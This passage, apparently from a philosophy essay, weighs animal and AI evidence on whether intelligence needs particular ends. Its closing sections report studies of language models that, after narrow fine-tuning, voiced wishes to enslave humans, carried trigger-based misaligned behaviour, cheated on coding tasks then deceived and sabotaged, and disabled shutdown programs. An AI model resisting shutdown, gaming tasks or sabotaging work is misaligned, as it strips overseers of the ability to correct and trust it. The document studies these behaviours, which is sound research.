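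Spurrett accepts most of the account of belief but objects that the body is a less reliable source of information than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that evolved to respond to digestible sugar, so the body's signals can be wrong even when they are not deceptive. Temperature is hard to measure even on a human face, where the ratio of cold to warm receptors is about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals to work out whether the person is cold, much as the warbler combines several cues about an egg.

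Spurrett's other objection is that an animal with perfect information about its needs still wouldn't know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink, or eat food with water in it. Each option takes a different amount of energy and carries different risks, which range from mild hunger, which an animal can survive many times, to being killed by a predator. A fixed ranking of drives will often be good enough, but Spurrett argues that an animal may do better with a general sensitivity to reward, which lets it compare different kinds of options and learn from how they turn out. He thinks means-end reasoning uses the same sensitivity to evaluate imagined outcomes.

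Spurrett's position is stronger, at least for rats. The body's signal of a sodium shortage was probably clear enough for Sterelny's account, but it had no built-in connection to a metal lever, so the rats had to use the signal to revalue something they had learned about. Sterelny could reply that he allows simple learning to create new connections between cues and responses, but the rats had learned to avoid the lever.

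The dispute also affects how easily animal minds could have had other ends. On Spurrett's account, natural selection can set which things an animal finds rewarding, but the machinery that compares them is fairly general and could presumably work with different rewards. On Sterelny's account, much of motivation consists of particular drives connected to particular responses, so giving an animal a new end would require more rebuilding, though the animal could still use its decoupled representations of the world to pursue that end.

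### Whether cleverer animals have looser ties

If knowledge that is separate from ends is so useful, we might expect the two to become less closely linked as animals become more intelligent. Sterelny's view suggests something like this, since he credits only humans and perhaps a few other species with planning based on preferences. Spurrett agrees that means-end reasoning is rare outside humans and incomplete even in them.

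Intelligent animals have flexible knowledge partly by definition. If intelligence includes skill at finding ways to reach goals, an animal that can use a fact for several purposes is, other things being equal, more intelligent than one that can use it for only one. It would be more informative to find that animals good at one kind of task, such as remembering many hiding places, also adjusted faster when their goals changed.

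If several species were trained to work for two foods and then put off one, differences in how quickly they stopped working for it would be hard to attribute to intelligence. Some species would learn the aversion more readily than others, and some would care more about food. The amount of practice would also matter. Adams's rats changed with practice from using their knowledge flexibly to pressing the lever out of habit, without becoming less intelligent, so a difference between crows and pigeons might only show that one had practised too much.

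Rats separate knowledge from motive well enough to turn towards a cue they had previously avoided, so this doesn't require an unusually large brain. People have the most flexible knowledge of any animal, yet they still get hungry and fall in love. Their flexibility gives them many more ways to pursue these ends, and some people will give up food or sex for something else they value, but it hasn't removed the drives.

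### What the altered ends had in common

Someone who holds the particular-ends claim can accept nearly all of these results. In the salt experiment, a rat with enough sodium avoids very salty water and a rat short of sodium seeks it out. Both reactions help keep the sodium in its blood within safe limits. Wild animals often run short of salt, so the rats had inherited, fully formed, the appetite that Robinson and Berridge triggered. A defender could say that the rats' basic end, keeping their bodies going, was the same on both days and that only the means had changed. Avoiding a food that has made an animal ill also serves that end.

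The mice without dopamine are harder to dismiss in this way, because they had stopped trying to keep themselves alive. But they had lost the pursuit of an end without gaining another, and they still liked food when they had it. Their bodies also kept maintaining themselves as long as someone fed them or gave them L-dopa, just as the hunger striker's cells keep repairing themselves. A defender of the particular-ends claim can again keep it by restricting it to a kind of self-maintenance that has little to do with what the animal wants.

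The experiments count against a fixed link between particular knowledge and particular ends. If learning that a lever predicts salt had been inseparable from wanting to avoid it, the rats would have had to relearn what the lever meant. But rats have no evolved response to a metal lever, so what they learn about it may be unusually easy to put to other uses. Tooby and colleagues' example of snakes is a partial exception, because knowledge that evolved along with a particular fear might be harder to separate from that fear. None of these experiments tried to separate them.

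None of these experiments gave an animal an end foreign to its evolution, either. That would require making a rat want, for example, to move blue beads from one side of its cage to the other, for no reward, more than it wanted to eat or to avoid being eaten. If the rat then remembered where the beads were, opened latches to reach them and carried on until it starved, the result would be much stronger evidence against the particular-ends claim than the salt experiment. An injection that wears off in a few days is unlikely to produce such a rat, which is one reason to look at changes in motive that animals can inherit.

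## Evidence from breeding, parasites and distant lineages

Breeders can change the intelligence or the motives of a population of animals over several generations and see whether the other changes too. Researchers have bred fish for larger brains, rats for success in a maze and foxes for tameness. Intelligence and motive both seemed to change in each experiment, but some doubt remains in each about which of them actually did.

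### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for brains that were large or small for their bodies. They couldn't weigh the brains of living fish, so they let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains. They repeated this in three separate stocks, each starting with 75 pairs. After two generations, brain size differed by 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines. Large-brained females did better at a task in which cards with two or four symbols marked the side of the tank where the food was. Large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

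The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested that the females might have differed in motivation. A larger brain needs more energy, so large-brained females might have fed more and had more chances to learn where the food was. In a reply, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) pointed out that every fish had eaten on every day of training. They also reported that in another test, of 24 females, the large-brained and small-brained fish didn't clearly differ in their willingness to eat an unfamiliar food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, later gave 120 guppies more pellets than they could eat and counted what was left. The large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per meal, 25 per cent more than the small-brained females' 37.4. The difference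 wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with only 12 tanks could easily miss a real difference of that size.

The males provide better evidence against Healy and Rowe's suggestion. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, large-brained males learned their way to a female faster. Hunger can't explain this, although a stronger interest in females might.

The improvement in learning was also fairly limited. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females from later generations to push aside a red or a yellow disc for food, then swapped the rewarded colour ten times. Large-brained and small-brained fish learned the first colour about equally well. The large-brained fish adjusted faster after the swaps, but neither group got better at adjusting with practice, as an animal might if it realised that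 the rewarded colour kept changing. On the first trial after a swap, before they could detect it, large-brained fish were more likely than small-brained fish to choose the old colour. Boussard and colleagues take this as a sign of better memory.

Breeding for brain size also affected how the fish responded to stress. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) put guppies one at a time into an unfamiliar arena, where a frightened fish tends to swim fast around the wall. Large-brained fish slowed down sooner and began to take more winding routes. Large-brained females also spent more time in the exposed centre, but large-brained males did not. After half an hour in a small, brightly lit beaker, large-brained fish of both sexes had produced less cortisol, a stress hormone, although large- and small-brained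 fish had similar levels when undisturbed.

This could mean that breeding for larger brains had weakened the fish's fear. But Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained fish may need less time to work out whether a new place is dangerous. If so, their motives needn't have changed. They could fear danger just as much as other fish but calm down sooner because they recognise more quickly that a place is safe.

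The same experiments also tested the guppies with an unfamiliar food, a pellet that sank to the bottom. The fish were used to feeding at the surface or in open water. In the statistical model's estimates, a typical small-brained female ate from the pellet on 90 per cent of occasions and a typical large-brained female on 78 per cent. For males, the figures were 42 per cent for small-brained fish and 22 per cent for large-brained fish. Kotrschal and colleagues think the large-brained fish kept more closely to their feeding routine. Weaker hunger in large-brained fish would also explain the result, but the pellet counts from 2015 suggest that large-brained females, if anything, ate more.

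### Rats that did well in one maze

According to *Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992), Edward Tolman, who ran the latent-learning experiments, also published the first study of breeding for maze learning. He gave up after two generations. Wahlsten (1972) explains that the maze was so unreliable that a rat's score on one occasion barely predicted its score on another.

Tolman's student Robert Tryon began again in 1927 with a better maze that had 17 blind alleys. Each rat ran it 19 times, and its score was the total number of blind alleys it entered (Hall, 1951). Tryon bred the rats with the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. By about the seventh generation, the scores of his "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats hardly overlapped.

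In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle took rats from Tryon's "bright" and "dull" lines, which had seemed to differ in intelligence, and gave them a wider set of tests, including other mazes and measures of fearfulness. He found no evidence that the bright rats were better learners in general. They were keener on food than the dull rats but less motivated to escape from water. The mechanical parts of the apparatus frightened the dull rats. Tryon's maze had mechanical doors along the way and food at the end, so it favoured rats that were keen on food and not afraid of the doors.

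A breeder who selects animals by their score on a test is selecting for everything that improves the score. Tryon tried to change his rats' intelligence but may mostly have changed their motives. With the guppies, a researcher could make the opposite mistake and take a difference in intelligence for a difference in motive, because a fish that understands its surroundings sooner can look less fearful than it is.

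If Searle was right, the two lines of rats had inherited different motives but roughly equal ability to learn, as we would expect if breeding can separate intelligence from motive. But Tryon had only one line of each kind, and inbreeding tends to make some genes common by chance. Some of the differences Searle found may therefore have had nothing to do with selection for maze performance.

### Foxes that follow a pointing hand

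In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia for tameness. In each generation, his team bred the animals that were least fearful and aggressive towards people. About 45 years later, the anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues tested whether kits from this population could use human gestures. They hid food in one of two places, and a person looked and pointed at the right one. The tame kits did as well as dog puppies and better than kits from a population not bred for tameness. Neither population had been selected for reading gestures, and Hare told Air & Space Magazine that the fearless foxes "hadn't been selected to be smarter".

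Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes an explanation in which the ancestors of dogs could already solve social problems, but fear or lack of interest stopped them from using that ability with people. A fox trying to escape, for example, is unlikely to notice where a person is pointing. On this account, breeding changed the foxes' motives, which led them to use their existing intelligence differently rather than making them more intelligent.

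The connection between inherited tameness and reading human gestures is useful to a breeder, but an animal can acquire the skill without being bred for tameness. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* says that some dolphins and seals seem to understand that human gestures communicate something, though usually after long contact with people. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* mentions a study in which intensive socialisation and training reduced some of the apparent differences between wolves and dogs.

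### Why a genetic link need not be a necessary one

Geneticists use the term "correlated response" for a change in one trait that follows from selection on another. The breeder's equation predicts such a change whenever the two traits covary genetically. They can covary because a single gene affects both traits, or because two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both.

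Crossing large-brained guppies with small-brained ones can help to show whether the same gene affects both brain size and calmness or separate genes do. If the genes were on different chromosomes and the descendants bred at random, the association between the traits would halve in each generation. After five generations, 1/32, or about 3 per cent, would remain. Genes close together on the same chromosome would take longer to separate. If the same gene affected both traits, the association would persist, but some other gene might still affect only one of them.

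Chance can produce a similar pattern without any genetic link, because a breeder keeps only a few animals from each generation. Repeating the experiment in separate stocks reduces this risk. With three pairs of lines, as in the guppy experiment, a trait unrelated to brain size would still differ in the same direction in every pair one time in four (2 × 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.25). A large difference in all three pairs would be more convincing, but it would still be evidence only about guppies. A necessary link would have to hold whatever genes an animal had, and also in minds without genes.

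If intelligence had to come with a certain strength of drive, we should see similar correlations in many species. Dougherty and Guillette (2018), in *Linking personality and cognition*, combined studies, covering 19 species, that tested the same individuals for learning and, in a separate task, for traits such as boldness, exploration, activity and aggression. Personality and learning were weakly related, but bolder animals learned faster in some studies and shyer ones in others. The direction varied so much that the average correlation did not differ significantly from zero.

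Dougherty and Guillette ignored the plus and minus signs to measure the strength of the relationship regardless of direction. An average calculated this way is above zero even if there is no relationship, because chance errors no longer cancel out. With 30 animals per study and no true correlation, for example, the average would be about 0.15. It therefore makes more sense to compare a small average with what chance would produce than with zero.

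They did find one more consistent pattern: animals bold towards a real or simulated predator tended to learn faster, but animals bold towards new objects or foods did not. Later results are also mixed. *Personality and cognition* (2024) reports that, across ten species of freshwater fish, the bolder species were better at telling larger shoals from smaller ones. But *Personality traits affect learning performance in dwarf goats (Capra hircus)* (2022) found no relationship between learning and either boldness or activity, each of which was measured only once.

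The tests may explain part of this disagreement. *Stressfulness of the design influences consistency of cognitive measures* (2023) gave wild mice more and less stressful versions of the same tests, and the correlations between personality and learning depended strongly on which version the mice took. A timid mouse may do badly in a stressful test because it is frightened, much as Tryon's dull rats did badly in a maze with machinery.

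These studies suggest that the strength of a drive can vary a good deal without a corresponding change in learning. They provide much less evidence about whether an animal could do without the drive, because shy goats still eat and bold fish still avoid some dangers.

### Rodents that approach cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect rats and mice but reproduces sexually only in cats, so it benefits if a cat eats an infected rodent. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald let rats explore pens where different corners smelled of the rats themselves, fresh bedding, a rabbit or a cat. Healthy rats avoided the cat's corner. Infected rats avoided it less, and some seemed to prefer it.

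Ajai Vyas and colleagues reported in 2007 that the effect was highly specific. Their infected rodents were attracted to the smell of cats but could still learn to fear other things. Their anxiety, sense of smell and learning in tasks that did not involve fear were also normal. This suggests that the parasite changed one inherited motive and left intelligence largely unchanged.

In 2020 Madlaina Boillat and colleagues disputed this. Their infected mice were less anxious in general, explored more, and lost some of their aversion to other predators as well as to cats. The changes were greater in mice with more parasite cysts in their brains, which suggests that inflammation was at least partly responsible. Some other studies have found memory problems in infected mice.

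If Vyas and colleagues are right, the infection provides good evidence that intelligence can survive the reversal of an evolved fear. But the infection isn't specific enough to show this if Boillat and colleagues are right that it affects much of the brain at once. Even a consistent loss of memory wouldn't show that memory depends on fear of cats, because brain inflammation could impair both.

Infected rodents still eat, drink and look for shelter, so a defender of the particular-ends claim can again reply that the remaining drives were enough.

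### Workers without offspring

Worker honeybees don't mate, and they rarely lay eggs while their colony has a queen, but they are good learners. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to choose whichever pattern matched one they had just seen. The bees then applied the rule to new patterns, and bees trained on smells applied it to colours. A drive to mate therefore does not seem to be one of the goals that cognition requires.

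Inclusive fitness explains the workers' care for larvae, as it explained their fatal stings. The larvae are mostly their sisters and share many of their genes. A male honeybee has only one set of chromosomes, so all his daughters receive the same genes from him. This makes the relatedness of two workers with the same father 0.75, compared with 0.25 for workers with different fathers. If ten males father equal shares of a colony, the average is:

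(0.1 × 0.75) + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.30

A worker bee's ends are very different from those of an animal that breeds for itself, but they served her ancestors' fitness in the same way. The contingency reading explains this more easily, because it holds that ends follow whatever passes on genes. The constraint reading fits the bees only if mating is left off its list of required ends.

### People who choose not to have children

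People often use their intelligence to prevent the result for which a drive evolved. Couples who use contraception still want sex, but they apply their knowledge of reproduction to avoid pregnancy. Similarly, people who choose diet drinks still like sweetness.

Most people who choose not to have children understand the alternative well. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 47 per cent of American adults under 50 without children said that they were unlikely ever to have any. Of those, 57 per cent said that simply not wanting children was a major reason. There is no reason to think that people who choose this predict or plan less well than parents, and some of them plan their finances, careers and travel in detail.

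It is also unclear whether greater intelligence leads people to have fewer children. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay compared the intelligence test scores of Swedish male conscripts with the number of children they later had. Men with higher scores tended to have more children, and those with the lowest scores had the fewest. Studies elsewhere have often found the opposite. The relationship probably depends on education, income and social customs, which suggests that intelligence by itself does not consistently raise or lower fitness.

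People without children show that high intelligence can occur with ends that greatly reduce fitness. This counts against any version of the particular-ends claim that includes a wish for offspring. But childless people still get hungry, avoid danger and usually want affection. Natural selection has also had little time to respond to modern contraception, since the pill has been available only since 1960, or two to three human generations. Any inherited traits that make people more likely to want children even when they can easily avoid having them should become more common.

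### Octopuses, apes and crows

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with, at most, a very simple brain. Octopuses therefore evolved whatever intelligence they have separately from apes and crows. In Indonesia, for example, researchers have filmed octopuses carrying coconut shell halves across open seabed and later sheltering in them. The shells were awkward to carry and gave little protection on the way, so the octopuses benefited only afterwards.

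Biologists often explain the intelligence of apes and crows by their complicated social lives, their need to find food that is hard to get, and their long lives, which give them time to learn. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019), by Piero Amodio and colleagues, points out that octopuses don't fit this explanation well. Most live for only a year or two, mostly alone, and get no care from their parents after hatching. The paper suggests that the ancestors of octopuses became easier prey when they lost their shells, which made a long life unlikely, but that their soft bodies let them exploit new places and foods where flexible behaviour was useful.

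Solitary animals may be able to become intelligent without the social motives of a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees compete for rank, form alliances and often make up after a fight. Many crows and jays form lasting pairs, and some help their parents raise later broods. Octopuses sometimes gather where shelter is scarce, but most avoid one another except to mate, and some eat members of their own species.

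| Animal | Company | Care of young | Mating | Food and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Mostly solitary | Mothers guard eggs but don't raise young | Usually late in life | Seek both, though brooding mothers usually stop eating |
| Chimpanzees | Groups with ranks and alliances | Mothers care for young for years | Yes | Seek both |
| Crows and jays | Pairs, families or flocks | Both parents usually feed the young | Yes | Seek both |
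| Worker honeybees | Colony | Feed the queen's larvae | No | Seek both, but may die defending the hive |

An animal can be intelligent without wanting company, caring for its young or trying to mate. Even an interest in food can disappear during an animal's life. After laying eggs, a typical octopus mother guards and cleans them, stops eating, and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky reported that removing two small glands from brooding mothers made them abandon their eggs, start feeding again and live much longer. Secretions from these glands had apparently changed the octopuses' motives.

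If the constraint reading is right, a mother's intelligence should decline as she stops maintaining herself. This is hard to test, because poor performance might result from starvation. Good performance would be more informative. If she could still learn where intruders came from and find new ways to protect her eggs, she would be using her intelligence for a goal that had displaced eating.

### What every lineage shares

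The remaining common factor is that every intelligent lineage has motives that lead its members to find food and avoid danger for at least part of their lives. In each lineage, they helped copies of the animals' genes survive, although in worker bees most of those copies are in relatives. These motives are far fewer than the drives that people and other mammals share, so the animal evidence supports only a modest version of the particular-ends claim, in which a mind needs some interest in keeping itself going, at least while it develops.

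Octopuses make it unlikely that intelligent animals seek food and safety only because they inherited these motives from one intelligent ancestor. But natural selection is still a cause that all separate lineages share. A newly hatched octopus has no parent to feed it, so without a motive to eat it would soon starve, even if it could learn and plan.

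## Evidence from artificial agents

Artificial agents can, in principle, show what a mind is like when natural selection didn't make it. An experimenter can also give thousands of copies of one agent different goals and compare the results, which isn't possible with animals.

The most capable artificial agents are still an imperfect test of whether intelligence requires motive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text written by people who wanted food, company and a long life. Training is also a form of selection, because it strengthens whatever improves the model's score, and abilities that don't improve it are unlikely to develop. Heylighen similarly argues that AI systems have evolved under pressure to be useful to people.

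A model that acts as though it wants to survive could have learned this from human writing. Finding a capable model that lacked that wish would be much more informative, because human writing can't easily explain its absence.

### Inherited goals in a simulated world

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in and predators. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves, and the evaluation network used what the agent sensed to score how good its situation was. If the score rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make that move again. Agents inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during their lives.

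The evaluation network played the role that hunger and fear play in animals. An agent could inherit a network that rated predators highly, and it would then learn to approach them by the same method that other agents used to learn to avoid them.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. But they reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials with each type of agent. Each trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

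| Type of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed network, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination did best again, but its populations lasted only about 60 steps longer than those with learning alone. Agents that could learn but not evolve inherited nothing, so selection could not have shaped their goals, yet their populations outlasted those with fixed networks by more than 100 steps. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement, which suggests that 2,000 steps was too short for selection to do much. The simulation is a clear example of goals and behaviour as separate inherited parts, but weak evidence about how much the content of the goals matters.

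Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) built a simulation in which agents decided for themselves whether to mate. When the agents were rewarded only for gaining energy, they lost interest in mating, which threatened to leave them without descendants. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem. The agents rewarded only for energy are a simple example of what the selection argument requires, learners whose ends don't serve fitness, and they became that way without anyone designing them to.

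### Rewards that work better than fitness

Unlike an animal, a simulated agent can use fitness as a guide from moment to moment, because the programmer can reward it every time its fitness rises. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether that is the best reward to give it. They took an agent *A* with a fixed way of learning and defined the optimal reward function as

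r* = arg max<sub>r</sub> E[F(h)]

Here *r* is a rule that assigns a reward to each of the agent's possible states, and *h* is the history of one life under that rule. *F* gives the fitness of the whole life. E[ ] is the average over many lives in environments drawn at random from some set, and "arg max" picks the rule with the highest average fitness. The agent learns only from *r*. *F* does not influence its decisions and is used only to compare rules.

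The search includes a rule that rewards fitness directly, so the best rule in the search can't do worse than that one, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The experiments show whether a different rule can do better.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations stayed the same throughout a life but varied between lives. Each meal relieved the agent's hunger for one step and raised its fitness by 1. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. The 36 squares, four combinations of hunger and thirst, and six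 actions required 864 estimates.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The one that produced the highest fitness gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward was 0.04 lower for each step the agent was thirsty, although thirst did not directly reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some functions penalized thirst so heavily that the agent seldom ate.

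With unlimited time, a Q-learner rewarded only for meals could learn that it needs to drink. A penalty for being thirsty saves it from having to learn this again in every lifetime. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) argues more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited abilities. This is a good explanation of why selection gave animals thirst and not just a wish for descendants.

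Another experiment produced something like play. Food was available only in boxes, and only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself. The agent spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so when the food arrived, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them.

These experiments give limited support to the contingency reading. The same learning method worked with thousands of different goals, and an agent that gave too much weight to thirst was still very good at avoiding it. But a table of 864 numbers is far simpler than a mind, and nothing the agent did could kill it. Someone who thinks cognition depends on mortality could reasonably say that the agent had no cognition.

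### Goals that make a learner more capable

Jessica Taylor, who has written several criticisms of the orthogonality thesis, argued in 2026 that rewards for intermediate steps count against it. Her example is Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools. An agent rewarded only for beating the game usually fails because it almost never wins by accident, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Programmers therefore use "reward shaping", which adds rewards for useful steps such as exploring or finding new resources. This makes the agent more likely to win, but it also learns to pursue things other than winning.

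Suppose a task takes 12 steps in the right order, and an untrained agent gets each step right by chance one time in ten. It would need about a trillion attempts to succeed once. If each step brought its own reward, the agent could master them one at a time, in about 120 tries. Danijar Hafner and colleagues used this approach in work published in 2025. Their program, Dreamer, earned a point for each of 12 milestones in Minecraft, from the first log to the diamond, and learned to collect diamonds without any human examples.

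Taylor concludes that for almost any agent design, some values are "especially smart", meaning that an agent with those values becomes more capable than the same agent with others. She accepts that some design might work equally well with any goal, but doubts that this is very relevant to the agents people build. She also thinks the effect of values on capability explains why evolution didn't give people a direct desire for inclusive fitness.

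Her argument is convincing about how agents learn. It doesn't show what an agent must want once it has become capable. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which behaviour is best. The extra reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* has to take the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score for how promising a situation is and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards. An agent gains by moving towards a promising situation but pays the gain back if it retreats, so it can't profit by going back and forth. It gets help with learning and can still end up with the behaviour that its original goal favours. The programmer has to know roughly what progress looks like, which natural selection never did.

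Taylor's argument supports a limited constraint, that a given learner in a given world does better with certain ends. In her example, those ends are exploring and gathering resources, which are useful for many purposes. Neither is an interest in staying alive for its own sake, so the argument gives little support to Jaeger's version of the particular-ends claim.

### Changing the values of a language model

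Heylighen argues that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values or goals of their own. Users supply the goals, and if the electricity failed, a model would stop without doing anything to restore it. He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because their values can't be separated from their knowledge. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. A model avoids searching through them by going straight to plausible continuations, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote its training text as well as on what they knew. He thinks, for example, that a model would practically never complete "Killing innocent people is" with "OK".

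The first claim counts against the constraint reading. Heylighen considers these systems remarkably intelligent, so if they have no drive to keep themselves going, they are an exception that should not exist if the constraint reading is correct. The second claim seems more favourable to that reading. If values allow a model to find the relevant continuations, changing the values should make its answers less relevant or less knowledgeable.

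In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues changed a model's values, partly by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the researchers called about 20 per cent of its answers misaligned, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. A version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to about 50 per cent in some models.

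A comparison model trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. That model's answers to other questions stayed normal. Both models had learned to write flawed code, so the skill alone can't explain the change in values. In another version, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a specific trigger, so the same network, with the same stored knowledge, could express either set of values.

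The original experiment left some doubt about whether the models still worked properly, because one of the smaller models often gave muddled answers after training on the flawed code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got a cleaner result later in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice and other harmful guidance. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, while 99 per cent were coherent. If the model had needed decent values to find coherent answers among those 10<sup>2000</sup> possible ones, its answers should have become incoherent without them.

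Coherence is a low standard of intelligence, since an answer can make sense without being clever. Simon Lermen and colleagues used a somewhat stricter standard in 2023, when they trained Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing harmful requests. Its scores on two general tests stayed about the same, though a habit of refusing is a weak example of a goal.

Language models learn more than the values that writers approve of, contrary to what Heylighen assumes. To predict novels well, for example, a model must also predict what murderers say. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI examined the internal activity of misaligned models and found a pattern that was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. A model's answers got worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's earlier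 behaviour. The model seems to have already learned several sets of values, and later training changed which set it expressed.

Values and knowledge are connected in some language models. Nobody trained GPT-4o to talk about enslaving people, but it did so after being trained on flawed code. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also began to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour didn't appear. Apparently cheating affects a model's other values when it implies something about the cheater's character. People make the same inference and have written a great deal about it, so the model could easily have learned the connection from human text.

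It is less clear that any of these experiments changed an end, since a model that states a wish to rule the world may do nothing about it in the next conversation. The sabotage is better evidence because it involved actions, while most of the other results are about stated values.

### Whether values converge as models improve

If intelligence required particular ends, we might expect models' values to become more alike as the models became more capable. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported something like this in 2025. They asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life, and calculated a score for each outcome from each model's choices. More capable models chose more consistently, and their scores were more alike. In some comparisons, models' own existence scored higher than the wellbeing of some people.

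Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the method later that year. Mazeika and colleagues had made the models choose one of two options. GPT-4o had appeared to value lives in some countries more than lives in others, but much of that preference disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it give a neutral answer. They also found that small changes in the questions' wording or format could change the results substantially. These findings make the values themselves doubtful, including the value a model seems to place on itself, but they don't directly explain why the scores of better models agree.

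A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the models learned from much of the same text. Suppose that each model's values combine a part that comes from the shared text with random errors of its own. The correlation between two models is then

shared variance / (shared variance + error variance)

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If better training reduces the variance of the errors to a tenth of what it was, the correlation rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The models' values converge only because both models have learned the same source more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspected that overlapping training data caused the convergence.

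Testing whether models have similar values because of shared training text or because of a constraint would require training equally capable models on texts that express very different values. If their values still converged, shared text couldn't be the reason. The experiments on flawed code and bad medical advice suggest that the values need not converge, since fairly small amounts of unusual training were enough to make a model's values differ from those of other models.

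### Models that resist shutdown

Heylighen's claim that a model wouldn't act to keep itself running is harder to believe now that models can run programs and change files, rather than only answer questions. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on, in up to 97 per cent of runs in some versions of the test.

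The models may have resisted shutdown because it would have prevented them from finishing their task, although their resistance looks like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the early results and suggested that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance they were studying disappeared. In Palisade's later tests, resistance depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, although some models still resisted when told not to.

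The models that stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions were clarified seem to have been protecting the task, as Bostrom's sand-counter would protect its power supply. Animals' avoidance of death doesn't usually depend on instructions in this way. Where resistance continued, it could have come from training that rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, or from the many stories in which machines refuse to let people switch them off. So Heylighen is wrong that these systems never act to stay running, but he may be right that they have no basic drive to do so.

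The models that allowed the shutdown are the more useful evidence because they could solve maths problems and write programs, and still did so once the instructions were clear. This counts against the particular-ends claim if the claim is that a capable mind must value its own continuation above its other ends. It doesn't rule out a weaker interest in continuing that the instructions outweighed.

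### Prediction without ends

Most artificial agents can't test the some-ends claim, because their designers give them a goal at the start. A language model trained only to predict text comes closer. Training reduced its prediction errors, but the model doesn't act to reduce them. If it is given half a shopping list, it continues the list but doesn't try to obtain lists that are easier to predict. It seems to be very skilled at prediction without having any ends of its own.

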